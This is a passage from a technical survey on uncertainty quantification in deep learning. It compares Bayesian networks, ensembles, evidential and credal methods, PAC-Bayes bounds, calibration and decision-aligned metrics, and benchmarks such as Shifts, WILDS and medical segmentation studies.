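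The sampler may not have converged fully. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that separate runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corruptions. But *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found a cause that better sampling would not remove. Its Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, against 69% for an ordinary network of the same design.

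The explanation is clearest for handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. These pixels have the value zero, so the training data contain no information about the weights that multiply them, and the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has random values for these weights. When fog or noise brightens the corners, the random weights affect the next layer. Ordinary training shrinks unused weights towards zero, so brighter corners have little effect on the network's output.

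The same happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies in the training data. With one prior, a convolutional Bayesian network dropped to chance accuracy on foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior with very little variance in the directions in which the training data do not vary, and it improved robustness. This supports their diagnosis, but it also means that the safety of an exact posterior depends on a prior designed for the expected shift.

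### What is proved about deep ensembles

The case for deep ensembles is mostly empirical. Gillis and Trappenberg still rated them the gold standard in 2026, based on their calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers justify ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that ensembles came closer than variational inference to the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method. This is a weak argument for safety, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse on corrupted images.

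Because the logarithmic loss is convex, the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of its members. For the half-covered sign, the five members gave probabilities of 90%, 80%, 10%, 70% and 20% to a speed limit of 30. If 30 is correct, their average loss is 0.92, and the loss of the averaged prediction, 54%, is 0.62. The inequality holds for every input, including unfamiliar ones, but it only compares the ensemble with its own members. If all five members give the correct answer a probability of 1%, the ensemble also gives it 1%.

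No comparable proof exists that an ensemble's intervals cover the true value at a stated rate. The ensemble's members also need not disagree on an unfamiliar input, since Young showed that their disagreement can vanish while the lack of knowledge remains.

Hein and colleagues' theorem indicates that, far from the data, each member of an ensemble becomes almost certain of some class. The ensemble's confidence therefore approaches the share of members that chose the most popular class. With five members, that share is a multiple of 20%, and it is 100% if they all agree. An engineer who needs a coverage guarantee must add a conformal step and accept its assumptions.

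### Evidential networks and the objection to their training

An evidential network is meant to estimate how much evidence there is for each answer. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual training does not encourage accurate estimates.

Consider a yes-or-no question. The network outputs a distribution over θ, the probability of yes, and training minimises the average loss over that distribution. For the squared loss of the original evidential network, with y equal to one for yes and zero for no,

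E[(θ − y)²] = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance only adds to the loss, so the best distribution has zero variance. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its weight on θ = 0.7, which amounts to infinite evidence. The optimum is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues show that the argument extends to any convex loss.

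They attribute the difficulty to the training data. A network can learn the probability of each answer because the labels are samples of the answer, but the data contains no samples of the network's own lack of knowledge.

Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a prior. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend this as a form of Bayesian inference in which each label counts as τ observations. But if W is the strength of the prior, their formulas imply that a sufficiently flexible network ends up with total evidence of W + τ on any input, however many similar examples it was trained on. With W = 2 and τ = 10, the reported uncertainty, W/(W + τ), is 17% after a hundred similar examples and still 17% after a million. Liu, Gao and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, and interpret it as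 uncertainty about the class probabilities for one fixed set of weights.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to analyse clicks on search results, gives a more modest reply. It accepts the proofs and treats the method as a heuristic. In practice, stopping training early and adding a penalty that favours spread-out distributions keep the network from reaching the degenerate optimum. The amount of uncertainty then depends on when training stops, so an engineer may use it to rank inputs after testing the ranking, but should not read it as a measure of how much the network knows. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) looks for a firmer basis by deriving the training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing lack of knowledge.

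### Credal and random-set networks

A credal network gives a range of probabilities for each class. A wide range, such as 40% to 90%, indicates little knowledge, and a narrow one around 50% indicates real ambiguity.

The random-set network in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) produces such ranges by giving weight to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If it puts 50% on {30}, 30% on {30, 50} and 20% on {30, 50, 80}, then the probability of 30 is between 50% and 100%, and the probability of 80 is between 0% and 20%. Ten classes can form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the method selects a small number of them before training, for example 20.

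Manchingal reports better robustness and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) also cites studies in which credal and random-set methods did better than their rivals and had tighter generalisation bounds. Such bounds concern average error, so they do not show that the true probability lies within the range for a particular image. This is also hard to check against labels, because each image normally has only one. A test for the calibration of set-based methods appeared in 2025, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) addresses the calibration of classifiers that predict distributions over probabilities. The ranges do not yet have a coverage guarantee of their own, and Manchingal also computes conformal prediction sets from the network's output.

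### What PAC-Bayes bounds certify

PAC-Bayes theory does give a guarantee for networks with random weights, and it holds even if the prior is wrong. The developer fixes a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces a new distribution Q. Let r̂ be the average error on n independent training examples when the weights come from Q, and let r be the average error on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

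kl(r̂, r) ≤ [KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

KL(Q, P) measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior, and kl is the same measure applied to two error rates. A poor prior makes the bound looser but not false. If n is 60,000, KL(Q, P) is 600, δ is 5% and the training error is 1%, the bound certifies that the error on new examples is at most 3.1%.

This is an average over inputs and over random draws of the weights, so, like marginal coverage, it can hide errors concentrated in snow. It also does not show whether the network's uncertainty is higher on the images it gets wrong. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) trains networks to minimise such bounds and certifies their error rate. Separately, it shows that some of the handwritten digits with the highest uncertainty could confuse a person, and presents this as a sign of promise for uncertainty estimation.

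A developer could get closer to the safety requirement by setting the loss to one when the network is confident and wrong, and to zero otherwise. The bound allows this because it works for any loss between zero and one. The certificate would then limit the remaining error rate. But with KL(Q, P) still at 600, certifying a rate of one in 20,000 would take about 12 million training examples with no confident errors, compared with 60,000 examples in a separate test set under the 3/n rule.

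## Choosing the measures of quality

Where proofs are missing or too weak, a developer has to compare methods by their results on labelled test data, and the ranking can depend on the measure. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and missing a case does 99 times as much harm as treating a healthy person. If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm, treating a patient whose probability of illness is f does 1 − f units on average, and leaving the patient untreated does 99f. The clinic should therefore treat every patient whose probability of illness is above 1%.

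Model A gives every patient a 2% probability of disease, so the clinic treats them all. Treating the 98% who are healthy produces an average loss of 0.98 per patient. Model B gives 50% to a group that makes up 3% of patients and includes 90% of the cases, and 0.5% to everyone else, so the clinic treats only that group. Needless treatments then add 0.012 to the average loss, and missed cases, which are 0.2% of all patients, add 0.198, for a total of 0.21.

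A's calibration error is zero, because it predicts a 2% risk and 2% of its patients are ill. B's is about 0.006, because it predicts 50% for the high-risk group, where 60% are ill, and 0.5% for the others, of whom about 0.2% are ill. Yet B does only about a fifth as much harm as A. A leads the clinic to treat everyone, so no ill patient is missed, but the clinic could do that without a model.

### Expected calibration error

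The figures of 0 and 0.006 are expected calibration errors, the most common measure of calibration and the one that Guo and colleagues used. For n test cases binned by predicted probability, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b. The measure rewards only the match between probabilities and frequencies, so model A gets a perfect score.

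The result also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 80% to 100%. The network is 82% confident on half the images in the bin and right on 92% of them, while it is 98% confident on the other half and right on 88%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin shows no error, although each half is off by 10 points. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error.

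With limited data, chance can raise the measured calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence near 90% on each of 200 test images. If the images are split into ten bins of 20, the share of right answers in a bin differs from 90% by about 5 points on average, and that average is the measured error. With 20,000 images it would be about 0.5 points. In simulations, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample.

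Their estimator keeps adding equal-sized bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. For ten image networks, they checked which of three recalibration methods the standard estimator and theirs would each select, using calibration curves fitted to the data as the reference. The standard estimator agreed with the reference for three networks, and theirs for seven.

Measured calibration still depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of the language model GPT-5.2 on exam questions and found that results with 10 and 20 bins had relative differences of up to about 13%. The model's stated confidences clustered at a few values, such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly put many answers in a different bin.

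*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if a model's probabilities can take every value around 50%, any estimator of the squared calibration error has a bias of at least 0.125 for some distribution, however large the test set. The paper's alternative measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error (the outcome minus the predicted probability) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same predicted probability, so any miscalibration they share makes the product positive on average, while their chance errors cancel out.

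On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls far below that error only if the miscalibration changes erratically from one predicted probability to the next. In experiments, it came closer to the true value than binning did. Without further assumptions, its margin of error with 10,000 cases is about 0.03 at 95% confidence. Because rankECE measures a squared gap, this corresponds to a typical gap of about 17 percentage points.

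Pooling all cases can hide poor calibration on rare conditions. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical diagnosis, found a much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, whatever the number of bins. Testers comparing classes should group patients by the model's output, not by their true diagnosis. Among patients who are all ill, the observed frequency is 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated.

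### Brier score and log-likelihood

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average of (f − y)², where y is one for yes and zero for no. If the true probability is p, its expected value is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at f = p. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second falls as the model separates ill patients from healthy ones. A's Brier score is 0.0196, all of it from the second term. B's is 0.0095, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.0003.

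The negative log-likelihood, the usual training loss, is also proper. It averages −ln of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that proper scores should replace calibration error as the measure of a model's probabilities. They would keep calibration measures as a diagnostic during development. Haußmann and colleagues explain that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes.

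The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. For an ill patient, it is 0.96 at a forecast of 2% and 0.99 at a forecast of 0.5%, although in the clinic the first leads to treatment and the second to a missed case. Log-likelihood, in contrast, is very sensitive to small probabilities. If a model gives the true answer a probability of one in a million, the penalty equals the total for about 131 right answers at 90% confidence, so one mislabelled test image can change how models rank.

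The more harmful model can also get better proper scores. Suppose model C predicts a 95% risk of illness for 1.5% of the patients, all of them ill, and a 0.5% risk for everyone else. It beats B on both scores, but it misses a quarter of the cases and its harm per patient is 0.50, more than twice that of B.

### Retention curves and error detection

Ranking measures test whether uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. To draw a retention curve, the tester removes the most uncertain cases step by step and plots the error rate among those that remain. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. The error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

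A worse classifier can have a better error-detection AUROC. Suppose one network misreads 10 of 1,000 signs, and its uncertainty on those 10 is no higher than on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.5. A second network makes the same 10 errors and 90 more, all 90 with higher uncertainty than any correct answer. Its AUROC is 0.95, but the only practical difference from using the first network is that the car hands control to the driver more often.

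The area under the retention curve avoids this fault because it includes the error rate, but it weights a few confident errors heavily. Among 1,000 cases, the most confident error adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking, mainly because of thresholds at which the system would answer almost no cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes replacing it with AUGRC, which averages the remaining error rate over all thresholds. The most confident error then adds only twice as much as the middle one. The paper also suggests limiting the average to the thresholds that matter in the application.

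The table compares the three clinical models. Higher is better for accuracy and error detection, and lower is better for the rest. Accuracy and both ranking measures count a patient as ill only if the predicted probability of illness is above 50%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0095 | 0.0050 |
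| Negative log-likelihood | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Area under the retention curve | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Cost per patient at 99 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Only the area under the retention curve ranks the models in the same order as the cost, and this agreement is a coincidence. If both kinds of error cost the same, C would be the best model, but B would still have the smallest area.

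### Coverage, set size and the worst group

Testers usually report coverage together with average set size, but that average can be misleading. A method that returns one label for 95% of traffic signs and all 43 classes for the other 5% averages 3.1 labels per sign. A method that always returns three labels has a smaller average, but a car that acts only on single-label sets could never use it. For such a car, the share of all signs that get a single label and the share that get a wrong single label are more informative.

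Worst-group coverage is the lowest coverage among listed groups such as fog, snow and night. It is biased downwards in small samples, because the lowest of many noisy results tends to be low partly by chance. If 20 groups of 100 images each have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 84%, or about 88% with 1,000 images per group. The tester should therefore report the size of each group and a confidence interval.

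Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others, so a test of 90% sets is poor evidence about the coverage of 99% sets built from the same model's probabilities.

### Decision-alignment

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask when a measure ranks models by their value to their users. They start with a family of decisions that differ in one parameter. In the clinic, this parameter is c, the loss from a needless treatment divided by the combined loss from a needless treatment and a missed case. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.01. The best rule is to treat whenever f, the predicted probability of disease, is above c.

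A measure M is decision-aligned with the family if there are fixed weights π(c), called a prior, such that for every set of test labels

h(M) = ∫ cost(c) π(c) dc

for some strictly increasing function h. Here cost(c) is the average cost of acting on the model's probabilities. Schneider and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ranking all models, ties included, exactly as their weighted average cost would.

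Calibration error fails because the same change to one patient's forecast can raise or lower it, depending on the forecasts for other patients. The clinic's cost is a sum over patients, so whether the change is an improvement cannot depend on those other forecasts. Suppose a bin contains one ill and one healthy patient, so the observed frequency is 50%. If the second patient's forecast is 48%, raising the first from 52% to 56% increases the error from 0 to 2 points. If the second patient's forecast is 44%, the same change reduces the error from 2 points to 0.

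Retention curves and error detection both fail because they depend on the order of all the cases. In one of the paper's examples, an ill patient's forecast drops from 90% to 51%, which is still on the right side of 50%. If the only other patient has a wrong forecast of 80%, the area under the retention curve rises from 0.25 to 0.75, because the tester now removes the correct forecast first. If the other patient has a correct forecast of 1%, the area does not change.

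Log-likelihood, the Brier score and accuracy are aligned with yes-or-no decisions, but each has built-in assumptions about cost. The weights follow from a short calculation. An ill patient with forecast f goes untreated whenever c is at least f, at a cost of 1 − c. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score:

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from f to 1 = (1 − f)²

A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log-likelihood:

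∫ (1/c) dc from f to 1 = −ln f

The Brier score weights all values of c equally, including those at which a needless treatment is worse than a missed disease. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad. With log-likelihood, the weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm.

Model C had a better Brier score than model B because four fifths of the score's weight falls on values of c above 0.2. B does less harm than C only when c is below 0.2, that is, when a missed case is more than four times as harmful as a needless treatment.

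Schneider and colleagues call all three priors pathological. They object to the log-likelihood's prior because, when one kind of error does almost no harm, treating everyone or no one is good enough. That objection is weaker when the danger is rare. In the clinic, c is only 0.01, but the 1% threshold is close to the disease's 2% frequency, and the choice of model changes the harm from errors nearly fivefold.

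The paper also covers selective prediction of numbers, where the system either answers and receives a penalty equal to its squared error, or abstains and receives a fixed penalty. None of the usual measures is aligned with these decisions, not even the area under the retention curve, which is meant for selective prediction. Log-likelihood becomes aligned if the predicted variances and the abstention penalties have a positive lower limit, but then it gives the most weight to the smallest abstention penalties. None of the usual measures is aligned with choosing the k best cases from a large pool, either.

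### Prior-weighted utility metrics and their tests

The remedy is to choose the decisions and the prior openly and measure quality by the weighted average cost. Schneider and colleagues call this a prior-weighted utility metric. It is aligned by construction and is also a proper score. For yes-or-no decisions, their default prior is a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.1. Its middle 90% covers cost ratios from about 29 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1.

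The clinic's ratio of 99 to 1 lies outside that range. B still scores best on the metric, at 0.0037 against 0.0042 for C and 0.017 for A, but the gap between B and C is much smaller than at the clinic's ratio. A clinic that knows its cost ratio should calculate the cost at that ratio directly.

To test the metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers and ten models for numerical prediction, from simple linear models to deep ensembles, on five public data sets each. They repeated the comparison 100 times and used Kendall's τ to measure how well each metric's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking by actual costs. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The table averages their median results over the five data sets.

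| Measure | Yes-or-no decisions | Selective prediction of numbers | Choosing the top k, classification | Choosing the top k, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching prior-weighted metric | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.58 | – | 0.00 | – |
| Accuracy, or squared error for numbers | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
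| Area under the retention curve | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.11 |

The new metrics had an advantage in these tests because Schneider and colleagues drew the costs from the same priors that the metrics use. Even so, log-likelihood came fairly close to them for yes-or-no decisions. When the researchers moved the peak of the cost distribution from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the new metric, that metric remained among the best aligned.

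Three case studies with real payoffs are a harder test. In the first, a wind farm bids in the electricity market a day ahead and abstains when its forecast is too uncertain. Both prior-weighted metrics had a median τ of 0.16, against 0.09 for squared error, −0.16 for log-likelihood and −0.24 for calibration error. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42, although the paper describes their alignment as stable and positive. Without ties, a τ of 0.16 means that the metric orders 58% of model pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

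The results were better for loans. For credit approval, the metric for yes-or-no decisions had the strongest alignment, although on one of the two data sets the real costs differed clearly from its prior. For peer-to-peer lending, the metric for choosing the top k came second. None of the experiments used camera images or medical scans. The theoretical case against ranking by calibration error is therefore stronger than the experimental case for any particular replacement.

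### When no use is fixed

A researcher who publishes a new method does not know whether a clinic or a carmaker will use it. Log-likelihood and the Brier score let others compare the method with earlier work without agreeing on how serious each kind of error is. They also make the comparison harder to bias. Schneider and colleagues warn that someone using a prior-weighted metric could choose the prior to favour a particular model, and they recommend reporting the usual measures beside at least two such metrics for different kinds of decision, with the priors stated.

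A Murphy diagram plots a model's loss at every value of c, so it requires no choice of prior. For the clinical models, B's curve would lie below C's up to c = 0.2 and above it after that. If one model has the lower loss at every value, it is the better choice for any yes-or-no decision of this kind, and it also does better on every proper score. If the curves cross, the reader can compare the models at the values of c that apply.

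Calibration error remains useful for finding faults that are easy to repair. But recalibrating B perfectly would change its probabilities to 60% and 0.2%, and the clinic would still treat the same patients at the same cost.

### A procedure for choosing measures

1. List what the system does with each output and what each outcome costs, including needless handovers. If a confident misreading of a sign costs 1,000 times as much as a handover, the cost per sign is 1,000 times the remaining error rate plus the handover rate. A threshold with 0.5% confident errors and 9.5% handovers costs 5.1, and a stricter one with 0.1% and 30% costs 1.3.

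2. Match the measure to the fallback. If a driver or doctor can always take over, use the cost from step 1. If doctors can re-read only a fixed number of scans, count the errors left in the rest. If the fallback can work with a short list of answers, measure coverage, set size and worst-group coverage. If there is no fallback, compare the costs of the actions themselves, as in the clinic.

3. If the costs are uncertain, plot the results over the plausible range. If a single number is necessary, use a prior-weighted metric. Schneider and colleagues suggest setting the prior's peak from one piece of expert knowledge, such as a missed case being about ten times as costly as a needless treatment, and its width from how sure the experts are. The developer should then check that the 5th and 95th percentiles are realistic, and repeat the ranking with a different prior.

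4. Calculate the chosen measure separately for each known hazard, and treat safety limits as pass or fail. Otherwise, fewer handovers in sunshine could compensate for more confident errors in snow.

5. Add a proper score and a plot of frequency against confidence to help diagnose the methods that fail.

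## Building a benchmark that others can share

Two teams can agree on a measure and still rank the same methods differently if they use different images, networks or training budgets. A benchmark fixes these choices in advance. The 2021 survey called for a common protocol of this kind. Researchers have since built many benchmarks, mostly from public photographs, and the results show that a ranking on one dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

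### From artificial corruption to real shifts

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They added blur, noise and other corruptions to standard test images at five strengths and tracked accuracy and calibration as the images got worse. Deep ensembles held up best. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images but fell behind as the corruption increased.

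Another weakness was that researchers often compared new methods with badly tuned versions of old ones. Google's Uncertainty Baselines (2021) addressed this with a repository of well-tuned implementations of standard methods that others can copy and modify.

Other groups replaced artificial corruption with shifts that occur in practice. A benchmark on diabetic eye disease tests whether a network refers the right photographs to a doctor. Its first version, in 2019, showed that some methods that ranked highest on small tabular data sets did worse than simpler baselines on eye photographs. A 2021 version trains networks on American patients and tests them on Indian ones. WILDS, from the same period, collects ten data sets with real shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals. It was designed to measure accuracy, but Seligmann and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare Bayesian methods. They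 found that ensembles, which are usually reliable, did poorly when the members were fine-tuned versions of one large language model.

Shifts (2021) came closest to real driving conditions, with vehicle data from a self-driving fleet. Developers train models on data from dry weather in Moscow and test them on data from other cities and from rain or snow. The benchmark uses retention curves to score errors and uncertainty jointly, so a method needs both accurate predictions and uncertainty estimates that identify its errors to do well.

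### What the broadest comparisons found

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, with five training runs each, to test whether any method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For all 12 methods that produce both estimates on ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

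Combining two unrelated methods gave much better separation. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. It was also the best at recognising corrupted images, but its score had no relation to how much human annotators disagreed about an image.

The choice of method made little difference for predicting errors. Most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's error-detection AUROC. Evidential networks did considerably better but were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy.

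*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares more kinds of uncertainty estimate on the same tasks, including credal sets, which give a range of probabilities for each class. A free software library of the same name supplies the methods and tests. The table shows part of the ImageNet results, averaged over three runs. The first results column gives the average accuracy as the network rejects more and more of its most uncertain images. The other two give the probability that an unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one. "Near" images show objects similar to the training classes, and "far" images show textures, plants and animals.

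| Method | Accuracy with rejection | Near unfamiliar images | Far unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper around an ensemble | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
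| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |

The ensemble's lead over a single network in the first column is less than one percentage point. Ensemble-based models took about 25 hours to train and a single network took three, so a developer who only wants to reject likely errors may prefer to use the extra computation to train a better single network. Ensembles and credal methods have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar images, but when an unfamiliar image resembles the training data, even the best of these methods rates it as less uncertain than a familiar one about a fifth of the time.

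Hofman and colleagues also varied the formula that turns an ensemble's outputs into an epistemic score. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.838 at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with entropy, but only 0.608 with a formula that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. The distance-based SNGP scored slightly higher than dropout with entropy but lower with the other formula, so a benchmark report has to name the formula as well as the method.

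### Medical images and roads

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to clinical use. The networks outlined lung nodules on CT scans, throat tumours on MRI scans, and parts of the optic nerve in eye photographs. Four or five specialists had marked each image. The researchers tested 19 combinations of an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty method, used the same basic network for all of them, and repeated every experiment five times.

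An ensemble of five ordinary softmax networks performed very well on all three tasks: detecting shifted images, matching the specialists' disagreement, and calibration. More elaborate models of ambiguity usually did worse, although calibration results depended on the data. These findings agree with the ImageNet results and make the ensemble a sensible default for a hospital.

Several details of the design would be useful in any medical benchmark. Christensen and colleagues kept all the slices from each patient in the same part of the data, since near-identical slices in training and test would make a network look better than it is. They also divided the uncertainty by the length of the outline, because large outlines have more uncertain pixels and a detector could otherwise flag every large nodule as unfamiliar. Only the eye photographs had a real shift, from one brand of camera to two others.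 The researchers simulated the shift for the scans.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured how well uncertainty identifies wrong pixels when noise and blur degrade medical images. Under strong degradation, the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one fell from 0.764 to 0.186, and the error-detection AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.655. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5, so the uncertainty lost about 42% of its advantage over chance, although the paper presents the fall as only 14%. All of that loss had already occurred under mild degradation, when the overlap was still 0.517 and the AUROC was 0.648. Mucsányi and colleagues found that error detection hardly changed on corrupted ImageNet images but deteriorated along with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

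For driving, *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review by researchers at the car supplier Bosch, lists conditions that degrade perception: rain, fog, snow, hidden objects, distance, and blocked or disturbed sensors. It also calls full ensembles impractical for real-time driving because of the computation they require. A driving benchmark that ignored computing time could therefore give its top rank to a method too slow to use in a car.

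### Substitutes for the missing truth

An ordinary data set does not contain the true probability of each label, so researchers who want to directly check a predicted probability use one of three substitutes.

The most common way to get true probabilities for a benchmark is to ask many people to label each image and treat their votes as those probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each of 10,000 images. With such data, Hofman and colleagues could check conformal prediction one image at a time. On microscope images of mouse bone, the prediction sets had about 90% marginal coverage, as intended, but only 74% to 79% of the sets, depending on the score, contained labels that together had at least 90% of the votes for that image. The credal sets did far worse, with fewer than 5% containing the distribution of votes for the same images.

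A small number of votes makes a noisy reference. If each radiologist has a 20% chance of marking a faint nodule, four radiologists will all leave it out 41% of the time, and the benchmark will record a doubtful case as certain. More votes do not help if everyone makes the same mistake, for example when snow makes a 30 sign look like an 80. Disagreement between people also measures ambiguity in the image, not a network's lack of knowledge. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method matches annotators' disagreement best on aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. This may not be a strength for the epistemic estimate, which should respond to unfamiliar anatomy even where all the annotators agree.

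With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the noise and so knows the right answer exactly, but the noise may be too simple. Some earlier benchmarks flipped labels at random, and Christensen and colleagues object that a few hand-written rules could model such noise perfectly. They also note that methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty on toy data often fail to do so on real data. Synthetic data are therefore most useful for rejecting methods, because a method that cannot recover simple, known noise is unlikely to cope with real problems such as a dirty camera lens.

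The third substitute is a reference posterior, which researchers compute with a sampler that needs a great deal of computation and then use to judge approximations that need less. The best-known example is the one Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues computed on 512 processors. An approximation that closely matches a reference posterior is faithful to Bayes' rule for one network and one prior. This is little evidence of safety, because the posterior from the 512-processor run did worse than ordinary training on heavily corrupted images, and a method that copied it perfectly would do just as badly.

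### How easily the order of methods changes

Rankings also depend on which training examples happen to be drawn. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods to predict numbers on one synthetic and four real data sets. For each training set size, from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random sets. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for predicted distributions of a number. From the 50 results they calculated the probability that one method is truly better than another on average. The table shows this probability for Monte Carlo dropout over a deep ensemble, so values near 100% favour dropout and values near 0% favour the ensemble.

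| Data set | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Energy use of buildings | 98% | 100% | 94% | 2% | – |
| Strength of concrete | 91% | 84% | 83% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Robot arm | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yacht resistance | 13% | 1% | 0% | – | – |

As the training set grew, the ranking of dropout and the ensemble reversed in opposite directions on two of the five data sets. Dropout won throughout on the robot arm data and the ensemble won on the yacht data, while neither ever won at the 95% level on the concrete data. The results on any one data set could not have been used to predict the results on the others.

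A real difference can also be too small to show up reliably when an experiment is repeated. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it had only a 72% chance of coming out ahead in a single new experiment.

On the concrete data set, with 500 training examples, 100 of them used for calibration, conformal prediction covered an average of only 59% of test cases over 50 repetitions, against a 90% target. Exchangeable data could not produce an average that low. The fixed test set probably differs systematically from the training data, or the code contains an error. Zhan and colleagues treat the low coverage as a normal difference between data sets, but the concrete comparison, and perhaps the yacht comparison, may partly measure distribution shift.

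The same team's *A Tale of Two Variances* examines how far one run can be from a method's average result. The team again trained each method 50 times at each size on six data sets, with a new training set and new starting weights every time. For a single network that predicts both a value and its own error variance, the typical deviation of one run from the average reached 40% on the robot-arm data and 94% on Seoul bicycle-hire data, where only 6% of runs came within 10% of the average. The typical deviation for deep ensembles on the bicycle data was 91%. For Monte Carlo dropout, it never exceeded 17% on either data set.

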